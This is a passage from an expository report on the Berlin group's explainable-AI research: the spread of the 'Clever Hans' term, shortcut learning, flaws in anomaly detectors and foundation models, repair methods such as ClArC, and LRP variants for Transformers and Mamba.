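The metaphor predates its use by Müller's group. Psychologists already used the horse's name for reliance on unintended cues, and Sturm had brought the idea into music research by 2014, in *A simple method to determine if a music information retrieval system is a "horse"*. A "horse" is a system that seems capable of a remarkable human feat but works "by using irrelevant characteristics (confounds)". Sturm repeated the definition in *On horses in MIR* (2014), an online post written after a talk about "horses" had confused many in the audience. In a 2016 paper, Sturm examined a neural network that sorted ten-second recordings into six ballroom dances, and asked whether its high accuracy was evidence of any musical knowledge.

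The group had reported the copyright tag in *Analyzing Classifiers*, a December 2015 preprint that became a conference paper in 2016, but did not use the horse's name for it until the 2019 paper. That paper cites Pfungst but not Bob Sturm (the Sturm in its reference list is a different researcher, who had worked with the group on brain signals). The group acknowledged Bob Sturm's earlier work a year later, when *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) cited his 2014 article for similar effects in information retrieval.

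The group also applied the term to cases other researchers had found. In their 2019 chapter, Samek and Müller list a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, and another that had learned to associate dumbbells with the arms lifting them. Gathering such cases under one memorable name probably helped the term spread.

Some later uses clearly draw on the Berlin group's work. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from TU Darmstadt, cites the 2019 paper for the term's meaning in machine learning. Delzer and Bender cite it too, but they work in TU Berlin's Machine Learning Group. Other authors took the idea from elsewhere. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* asks whether systems that combine images and text are "horses", and credits Sturm.

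The name has also reached fields far from image classification:

- **Genetics.** *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* applies it to models that should identify the mutations that drive cancer, but instead learn which genes such mutations tend to be in.
- **Drug design.** *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* uses it for networks that seemed to predict how strongly a compound binds to a protein, when they had largely memorized similar compounds.
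- **Speech.** *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) has it in the title, and mentions detectors of fake voices that may have relied on patterns of silence.

A January 2026 review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, calls the effect a "diagnostic metaphor" and retells Pfungst's investigation. The name alone doesn't show that any of these authors got it from Müller's group, because the story of the horse was already famous.

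"Shortcut learning" is the main rival term. Robert Geirhos and colleagues set it out in a 2020 paper. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* summarizes their definition of a shortcut as an unintended solution that still performs well on the training data, and it treats Clever Hans behavior as the same thing. It also distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is in the data, from a shortcut, which exists only once a model relies on that correlation.

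"Shortcut" seems to be more common among specialists. Of seven earlier surveys the Darmstadt researchers list, five are about "shortcuts", one is about "confounders" and one is about "spurious correlations". None uses "Clever Hans" as its main term. Delzer and Bender complain that researchers who use different names for the problem mostly cite their own communities, so those who use one name can miss a good remedy published under another.

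### Anomaly detection without labels

The classifier that relied on the copyright tag had learned from labeled pictures. Anomaly detection usually has no labels for defects, because they are rare and varied, so the model has to learn from normal examples.

Ruff's 2018 deep one-class method uses a neural network φ to turn each input x into a list of numbers, treated as a point in space. Training brings normal examples close to a fixed center c by reducing their average squared distance from it, ‖φ(x) − c‖². The same squared distance is the anomaly score for new inputs. If the center is (0, 0), an input that lands at (0.1, 0.2) scores 0.05, while one at (3, 4) scores 25. The network needs some constraint, since otherwise it could send every input to the center and score everything zero.

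Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues compared a model of this type with a kernel density estimator and an autoencoder. The kernel density estimator scores an image by its distance from the training images. The autoencoder compresses an image, reconstructs it and uses the reconstruction error as the score. They tested all three on altered handwritten digits and on MVTec, a collection of photographs of industrial products in which people have marked the defective pixels.

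These marks made it possible to compute a "Clever Hans score", which is detection accuracy minus the similarity between the relevance map and the marked defect, both as percentages. For toothbrushes, the deep one-class model had a detection accuracy of 96.4% and a Clever Hans score of 76.0, so its maps were only about 20% similar to the marks. In one picture of an open zipper, the relevance was mainly along the edge of the fabric rather than at the opening.

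Kauffmann and his co-authors attributed the problem more to the models' structure than to the data. For example, distances between images with very many pixels tend to become nearly equal. The kernel density estimator then measures little more than an image's distance from the average normal image, so ordinary wood grain can affect the result more than small holes. Averaging the three detectors' scores reduced the Clever Hans score, although the deep model alone was still more accurate.

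The Clever Hans score can overstate a detector's faults because it blames the detector for any mismatch, including those caused by errors in the relevance map. It also gives a poor score to a detector that responds only to the edges of a stripe, even though that detector has arguably found the stripe. The study also widened the meaning of "Clever Hans" from reliance on a spurious correlation to any right answer based on the wrong features.

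### Flaws that pass from one model to many

The group then turned to foundation models. Such a model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, on which developers train small classifiers for many different tasks. A flaw in the representation can therefore affect all of those classifiers. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such flaws and reported their results in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, a 2024 preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in revised form in 2025.

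A representation has no class score to explain, so they explained similarity instead. The similarity of two images x and x′ is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers in their representations, Σₖ φₖ(x) φₖ(x′). BiLRP, an extension of LRP, divides this sum among pairs of pixels, one from each image. For every k, it runs LRP on φₖ in both images, multiplies the score of each pixel in one by the score of each pixel in the other, and adds up the results over k. Suppose the representations are (2, 1) and (3, 1), so their similarity is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. If printed text alone produces the first number in both images, BiLRP assigns 6 of the 7 to the two pieces of text.

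**COVID-19 X-rays.** The researchers combined 2,597 older scans without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 scans from a mixed collection on GitHub, 342 of which showed COVID-19. They trained a classifier on representations from PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH test scan correctly but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the healthy GitHub scans. BiLRP showed that much of the similarity between COVID-19 scans came from text printed on them.

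The 40% figure is less precise than it appears because it represents ten of only 25 GitHub scans without COVID-19 in the test. Other researchers had reported in 2021 that COVID-19 detectors relied on shortcuts. The new finding is that the foundation model had this problem before anyone trained a classifier for the disease.

CLIP, a general model that learned to match images with captions, also gave a lot of weight to text. A classifier built on it sorted trucks into eight types with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers added a logo to every picture. Accuracy barely changed for SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learned from images alone. But many fish pictures include the person holding the fish, and these two models were less accurate on pictures with people than on the full set, by 3.6 points for SimCLR and 7.5 points for Barlow Twins.

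The pattern fits the researchers' explanation that the training method matters. Captions often repeat words visible in a picture, so CLIP's training rewarded recognizing text. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to match different crops of the same image, and a person in the middle is likely to appear in both. However, CLIP is a debatable example of learning without labels because people wrote the captions.

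A simple detector called D2Neighbors, which compares images pixel by pixel, missed 4% of factory defects. After the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, it missed 26%. LRP had shown that the detector relied partly on very fine detail, which the new method smoothed away. The smoothing lowered all the anomaly scores, so resetting the alarm threshold might have reduced the number of missed defects.

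The repairs were simple. The researchers removed the parts of an early layer in CLIP that responded most strongly to text, and they blurred each image before the defect detectors analyzed it. The table gives the results, including those for PatchCore, a more advanced detector. The F1 score is high only if a detector finds most defects and raises few false alarms.

| Model and measure | Change to images | Before repair: original → changed | After repair: original → changed |
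|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, accuracy on trucks | Logo added | 85.0% → 80.5% | 85.2% → 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, F1 score | New resizing | 0.92 → 0.80 | 0.94 → 0.93 |
| PatchCore, F1 score | New resizing | 0.92 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.96 |

The repairs did not reduce performance on these tests, but the tests covered only flaws the researchers had already found. A CLIP model that is less sensitive to text would presumably be worse at reading signs. The preprint gives no repair results for the COVID-19 classifier, the most worrying case.

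BIFOLD announced that the study had shown Clever Hans effects in unsupervised models "for the first time". That claim is fair for foundation models, but the group had already reported such effects in anomaly detection in 2020. The German news site heise online covered the study in *Smart Hans effect* and retold the story of the horse for general readers.

### Removing a Clever Hans strategy

Deleting the affected pictures and retraining the model is the most obvious remedy, but Anders and colleagues point out that it also discards useful information and can be expensive. Their alternatives, a set of methods called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), appeared in a journal in 2022. They extended SpRAy to find suspicious cues in large collections, including ImageNet and a set of skin lesion photographs, and then reduced the model's dependence on those cues.

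ClArC first compares a layer's outputs for pictures with and without the cue to find a direction v that represents the cue. One version, P-ClArC, replaces each output x with x − v(v · (x − z)), where v has length 1 and z is the average output for pictures without the cue. Suppose a layer has two outputs, the first represents the copyright tag, and its average without a tag is 0.2. P-ClArC then changes the outputs for a tagged horse picture from (5, 3) to (0.2, 3), so the tag no longer has any influence. Another version, A-ClArC, instead adds the cue to pictures of every class and continues training, so that the cue no longer indicates the class.

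P-ClArC needs little or no new training, but it can reduce accuracy because it changes every picture, tagged or not. If the shape of a horse also raises the first output, an untagged horse at (2, 3) moves to (0.2, 3) too and loses some of the genuine evidence that it is a horse. Delzer and Bender add that a misleading cue for one class may be a legitimate feature of another, and P-ClArC removes it from both.

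ClArC works only on cues that someone has found. Lorenz Linhardt, Müller and Montavon addressed undiscovered cues in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (2024). A user checks explanations for a set of examples, and the method then weakens the parts of the network that those examples barely activate. This can remove a cue nobody has noticed, but it can also remove useful features missing from the examples.

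How much accuracy a model loses after a repair depends on the test pictures. If they contain the same misleading cue as the training data, removing the model's reliance on it can lower the score even when the model has improved. A fairer test uses pictures in which the cue and the right answer no longer go together.

Delzer and Bender tested several repairs with little data and very strong spurious correlations. Methods based on explanation generally did better than the others. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent. It adds training images altered just enough to change the model's answer. Bender helped to invent that method, so an outside team should repeat the comparison. Most of the other repairs need labels showing which pictures contain the cue, and these were often hard to get from SpRAy when the cue was complex or very few pictures broke the pattern. The shortage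 of such pictures also made it hard to choose a repair's settings reliably.

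## What has the group done with explanation in large models, medicine and science?

In BIFOLD's *New Whitepaper on XAI*, Samek divides the history of XAI into three waves. Researchers began by explaining single predictions, with methods such as LRP. They then looked inside models for the features that individual neurons respond to, and more recently have tried to inspect whole models systematically. A 2025 press text from Fraunhofer HHI dates the waves to 2012–2018, 2018–2023 and 2023 to the present.

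This history is more accurate for the Berlin group than for the whole field. All but one of the methods Samek names are from Berlin, and Müller was already explaining single predictions in 2009.

### Concepts inside a network

An LRP map shows which parts of a picture contributed to the network's output, but not which features the network detected there. If a map highlights a bird's wing, the network may have responded to its color, feathers or outline. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Reduan Achtibat, Lapuschkin, Samek and others published in 2023, separates these possibilities by tracing relevance only through chosen neurons.

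CRP runs ordinary LRP from the output to a layer inside the network. It sets the relevance of every neuron in that layer except the chosen one to zero, then continues down to the pixels. Suppose the score for "bird" is 10, and three neurons in the layer have relevances of 6, 3 and 1. Keeping only the first neuron gives a map whose pixels add up to 6. The separate maps for all three neurons add up to the ordinary map.

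To find out what a neuron represents, researchers collect the pictures that activate it most, a technique called activation maximization. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), the preprint of the CRP paper, gives the example of a unit that responds to animals on branches. For a picture of a bird called a bee-eater, CRP traced this unit's relevance to lower units that respond to feathers, threads or fur together with horizontal structures.

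A person still has to name each concept, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Müller, Montavon and two colleagues therefore developed a related method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis, to find meaningful combinations of neurons.

### Auditing every neuron

Large networks have too many neurons for people to examine one by one. SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, developed at HHI with Samek and Lapuschkin, gives most of this work to a second model. This is usually a version of CLIP, which gives a picture and a fitting text similar lists of numbers. The method has three steps:

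1. Collect the pictures that activate each neuron most, and use CRP to crop them to the relevant part.
2. Run these crops through CLIP and average the results, so that each neuron has one list of numbers, ϑₖ.
3. Use CRP to compute how much each neuron contributes to each prediction.

A user can then type "watermark" and find the neurons whose lists are most similar to CLIP's list for that word. Neuron k's score is s(v, ϑₖ) − s(v₀, ϑₖ), where s measures similarity, ϑₖ is the neuron's list, v is CLIP's list for the word and v₀ is its list for an empty text. If a neuron's similarity is 0.30 to "watermark" and 0.22 to the empty text, it scores 0.08.

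One audit examined how ResNet50, a standard image classifier, recognizes an ox. The researchers listed valid features, such as curved horns, and spurious ones, such as palm trees. Some of the neurons that mattered for "ox" represented palm trees, carts and Indian people, which often appear in the training pictures of oxen.

The researchers then generated pictures with these features but no ox. When one had only a single feature, a picture of a real ox scored higher in more than 98% of comparisons. With all three features, this fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the generated pictures. The researchers also audited 26 other classes and found that the network relied partly on spurious or background features for every one, such as snow for "shovel".

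Another audit covered a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Under the ABCDE rule, dermatologists look for asymmetry, ragged borders, unusual color, large diameter and change over time. The network had learned some valid signs, but it also relied on rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. The researchers removed 40 of the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer because they represented these unrelated features, but adding a red tint still cut accuracy on pictures without melanoma by more than 20%. Retraining the network on pictures with rulers, plasters and red tints added at random worked much better.

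Samek compares SemanticLens to checking an Airbus A340-600, whose engineers must know the function of each of its more than four million parts. The melanoma audit shows the limits of this comparison. Nobody designed each neuron to perform a function, and other neurons can carry the same information after the suspicious ones are removed. The labels also depend on CLIP, a model in which the group had found a Clever Hans effect.

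### Adapting LRP to language models

Most language models are Transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and use attention layers to combine information from different tokens. An attention layer computes weights A and uses them to average the tokens' values V, so its output is A·V.

The older rules for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assume that a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. In attention, the weights and the values they multiply both depend on the text. For example, a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 give a product of 2. Multiplying each factor by its slope (the derivative of the product with respect to that factor) assigns 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, so the total relevance doubles from 2 to 4.

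Two other steps cause problems:

- **Softmax.** This function turns raw scores into attention weights that add up to 1: sᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ). If four tokens all have a score of zero, each still gets a weight of 0.25, so the scores can't account for the whole output. Rules that force all the relevance onto them can give wildly unstable results.
- **Normalization.** Transformers repeatedly divide a layer's numbers by their overall size or spread. Doubling all the numbers therefore leaves the result almost unchanged, and a slope-based rule loses more than 99% of the relevance.

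*XAI for Transformers* (2022), which Müller and Montavon co-authored, deals with these problems by treating the attention weights and the normalizing factor as constants. This restores conservation, but no relevance reaches the calculation that produced the attention weights. The explanation therefore leaves out why the model attended to one word rather than another.

AttnLRP, a method from HHI (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), fills this gap. It splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors, so each factor in the example above receives 1. For softmax, it assigns xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ) to each score xᵢ, where sᵢ is the corresponding attention weight and Rᵢ is the relevance of that weight. A constant term absorbs the remaining relevance. Achtibat and colleagues kept the 2022 treatment of normalization and derived it from deep Taylor decomposition.

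They compared methods with a text version of the pixel-destroying test, replacing words in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. The faithfulness score is the area between the two curves of the model's output, so a higher score is better. For question answering, they counted how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer.

| Method | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answer found |
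|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% |
| LRP, 2022 version | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% |
| Input × gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% |

AttnLRP did not lead in every test. On Mixtral, AtMan, a method that suppresses tokens and measures the effect, marked the full answer more accurately. On an image Transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the 2022 version 2.53, but the 2022 version reached 6.06 once it used the same rule favoring positive contributions, so most of the gain on that model came from the rule rather than from the new treatment of attention.

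Achtibat and colleagues also used AttnLRP to find neurons to change. A small language model completed the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and one of the most relevant neurons responded to text about cold. They switched that neuron off and strongly activated another associated with sweets. Its output then placed ice bears in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This tests the explanation by changing the model's behavior, as cutting out the copyright tag did.

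Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that LRP methods for Transformers ignore positional encoding, the information about where each token is in the text, and that this breaks conservation. One of them, Lior Wolf, co-authored the 2022 paper with Müller and Montavon.

Mamba models need different rules because they read a text in order and keep a running summary of it. At step t, the summary is hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, where xₜ is the new input, Aₜ controls how much of the old summary to keep, and Bₜ controls how much of the new input to add. Both depend on the input, so conservation fails here too. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon, Müller et al., 2024) treats Aₜ and Bₜ as constants and corrects the rules for two other parts of the model.

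On an image classifier built on Mamba, their method had a faithfulness score of 4.7, compared with 2.7 for the best competing method. Without the correction for the running summary, it scored 0.14. As with constant attention weights, the drawback is that the map can't show why the model kept one piece of information and discarded another.

The researchers used these maps to check whether Mamba uses distant text. They had a small Mamba model continue 127 long passages. Most of the relevance was on the last few tokens, but some was on much earlier ones. For instance, when the model gave 1972 as the year of an album's release, the map highlighted dates from earlier in the passage. BIFOLD's *Making ML models more transparent* reports that Mamba sometimes uses information from several thousand words back.

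### Combinations of words and neurons

Scoring each word separately can miss how words change meaning in combination, as in "not good". Symbolic XAI, by Thomas Schnake and colleagues, estimates the relevance of logical statements about the input, such as "the review contains both 'not' and 'good'".

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026), by Xiong, Schnake and colleagues including Montavon and Müller, builds on the relevance of "walks", paths through a network that pass through one neuron in each layer. It extends this idea to any set of neurons by scaling the relevance of all walks to add up to 1, then summing the relevance of the walks that pass through the set. This makes scores from different layers comparable, which earlier methods for inner neurons did not guarantee.

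The rules resemble those of probability. The relevance of neuron a given neuron b is R(a | b) = R(a, b) / R(b). If walks through a "face" neuron have a total relevance of 0.5, and those that also pass through an "eye" neuron have 0.3, then R(eye | face) is 0.6. Unlike probabilities, these numbers can be negative or greater than 1, because relevance can count against a prediction.

Five layers of 100 neurons have ten billion walks, so the method adds up relevance layer by layer instead of listing every walk. Xiong and colleagues used it to trace groups of units that work together in VGG16, an image network from 2014. They have not yet shown that it is useful for large language models.

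### Use by language-model researchers outside Berlin

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, often by finding circuits, which are small sets of components that produce a particular behavior. Samek describes second-wave methods such as activation maximization and CRP as the foundation of this field, which is too strong a claim for CRP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work on circuits from 2020, two years before the CRP preprint.

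LRP did find early users there. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to Transformers to measure the importance of attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. According to its subtitle, specialized heads "do the heavy lifting" and "the rest can be pruned".

A more direct link is relevance patching, from *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025). Two of the four authors are at TU Berlin and BIFOLD, and another is Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability. In activation patching, researchers replace one component's activity with its activity on a different prompt and measure how the answer changes. Doing this for every component of a large model is slow, so relevance patching approximates the result.

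A common shortcut for activation patching multiplies the change in each component's activity by its gradient. RelP replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. The test prompts were sentences like "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the model should answer "Anna". RelP matched true activation patching better than the gradient shortcut did across the eight models tested. The difference was especially large for one type of component in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the gradient shortcut.

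The best outside evidence for RelP comes from Arora and colleagues at Stanford University and the research organization Transluce. They looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that match verbs to subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". RelP outperformed integrated gradients, the usual method, in almost all settings, and needed one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behavior on this task almost perfectly.

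Relevance propagation was responsible for only part of that success. Measuring neurons at an earlier point in each layer had already made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and RelP then closed the remaining gap to more elaborate methods. Arora and colleagues developed the technique independently at the same time, but they credit LRP for one of its rules. They also note that most circuit research still uses integrated gradients, so LRP is far from standard in that field.

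### Finding faults in tissue analysis

Pathologists diagnose cancer from stained tissue, and a network trained on their images can pick up accidental patterns in how people selected or labeled them. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020), Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues tested whether LRP could reveal when this happens. The team included Müller, Samek, Lapuschkin, Binder and Klauschen.

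One data set had 2,116 breast tissue images, each labeled only by the cell in its center. The network learned to concentrate on the center, as the heatmaps showed. The researchers had deliberately strengthened this tendency by leaving out the random shifts they normally used in training. The network did well on test images from the same set but sometimes missed cancer cells elsewhere in the picture. Training on random crops spread the relevance more evenly and improved a standard measure of cancer-cell detection by 5%.

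They deliberately created two other faults. In one experiment, they put a colored square, 5 pixels wide, in the corner of every cancer image. The network reached 100% test accuracy, but its heatmaps highlighted the square. In the other, they left dead tissue out of the training images, and the network mistook large areas of dead tissue for cancer.

The heatmaps also revealed a weakness that the researchers had not introduced on purpose. In two of the five test images, a melanoma network gave some positive relevance to immune cells that had entered the tumor, although a pathologist had not marked them as cancer.

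In most layers, Hägele and colleagues used the positive-only rule, which critics had shown can produce nearly the same map for different classes. Their networks trained with and without a planted fault produced different maps of the same tissue, so the maps did depend on what each network had learned. But the researchers could easily recognize the planted faults because they knew what to look for.

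It is unclear how much of this research the pathology company Aignostics uses in its products. Its links to Ruff and to the 2025 lung cancer study show shared people and projects, but not that its software relies on LRP.

### Software

The group has released code that makes its methods easy to try. Its LRP toolbox dates from 2016, and Hägele and colleagues used an LRP implementation for Caffe, an early deep learning framework. Zennit, a later library by Christopher Anders, Lapuschkin, Müller and others, works with PyTorch, now one of the most popular frameworks. SemanticLens builds on Zennit and its extension for CRP, and LXT applies AttnLRP to language models such as Llama.

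People can also use the newer rules without these libraries, because implementing many of them only requires making PyTorch treat part of a calculation as constant when it computes gradients. Arora and colleagues did this in their own code. But LRP needs access to a model's internal values, so outsiders can't apply it to a model whose developer keeps those values private.

### What members of the group want from explanation

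Samek mostly presents explanation as a way to check and control AI systems. In the SemanticLens paper, he and his co-authors argue that relying only on a model's output is often unacceptable in medicine or autonomous driving. They also cite the EU AI Act as evidence that transparency is needed. In the Fraunhofer HHI press text, he predicts a shift from explanations after the fact toward "interactive, integrative approaches" in which people and AI systems work together.

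Samek was first author of a 2025 German white paper on who needs which explanation, and for what purpose. It uses seven fictional people, from an AI specialist to an ordinary user, to show how needs differ. A heatmap that helps a developer find a bug may be useless to someone whose bank has refused them a loan.

Müller talks more about understanding in the sciences. In BIFOLD's *Fundamental research shaping modern AI* (2026), he describes two specialized foundation models he helped develop, SO3LR for quantum chemistry and Atlas-2 for tissue images. He calls such models important first steps but says "AI is far richer than just foundation models". He plans to spend part of his Leibniz Prize money on connecting the chemistry models with real experiments. In medicine, he wants to combine tissue images with protein measurements and radiological data.

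He also insists that young scientists learn the mathematical and technical foundations of their field, because otherwise they can't judge whether AI-generated results are correct. An explanation is only useful to a scientist who knows enough to question it. For example, VGG16 correctly rated rotated copies of a picture as similar, but BiLRP, which Müller and Montavon developed with historians of science, showed that the rating was based on a small circle in the center that looked the same after rotation.

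Müller's public lecture in Vienna on September 22, 2026, had a similar focus. According to ISTA's *AI for the Sciences*, he would discuss medicine, possibly chemistry, and how explaining models can improve scientific understanding. The announcement also listed a brief discussion of "perspectives and limitations", but not AI risk or regulation.
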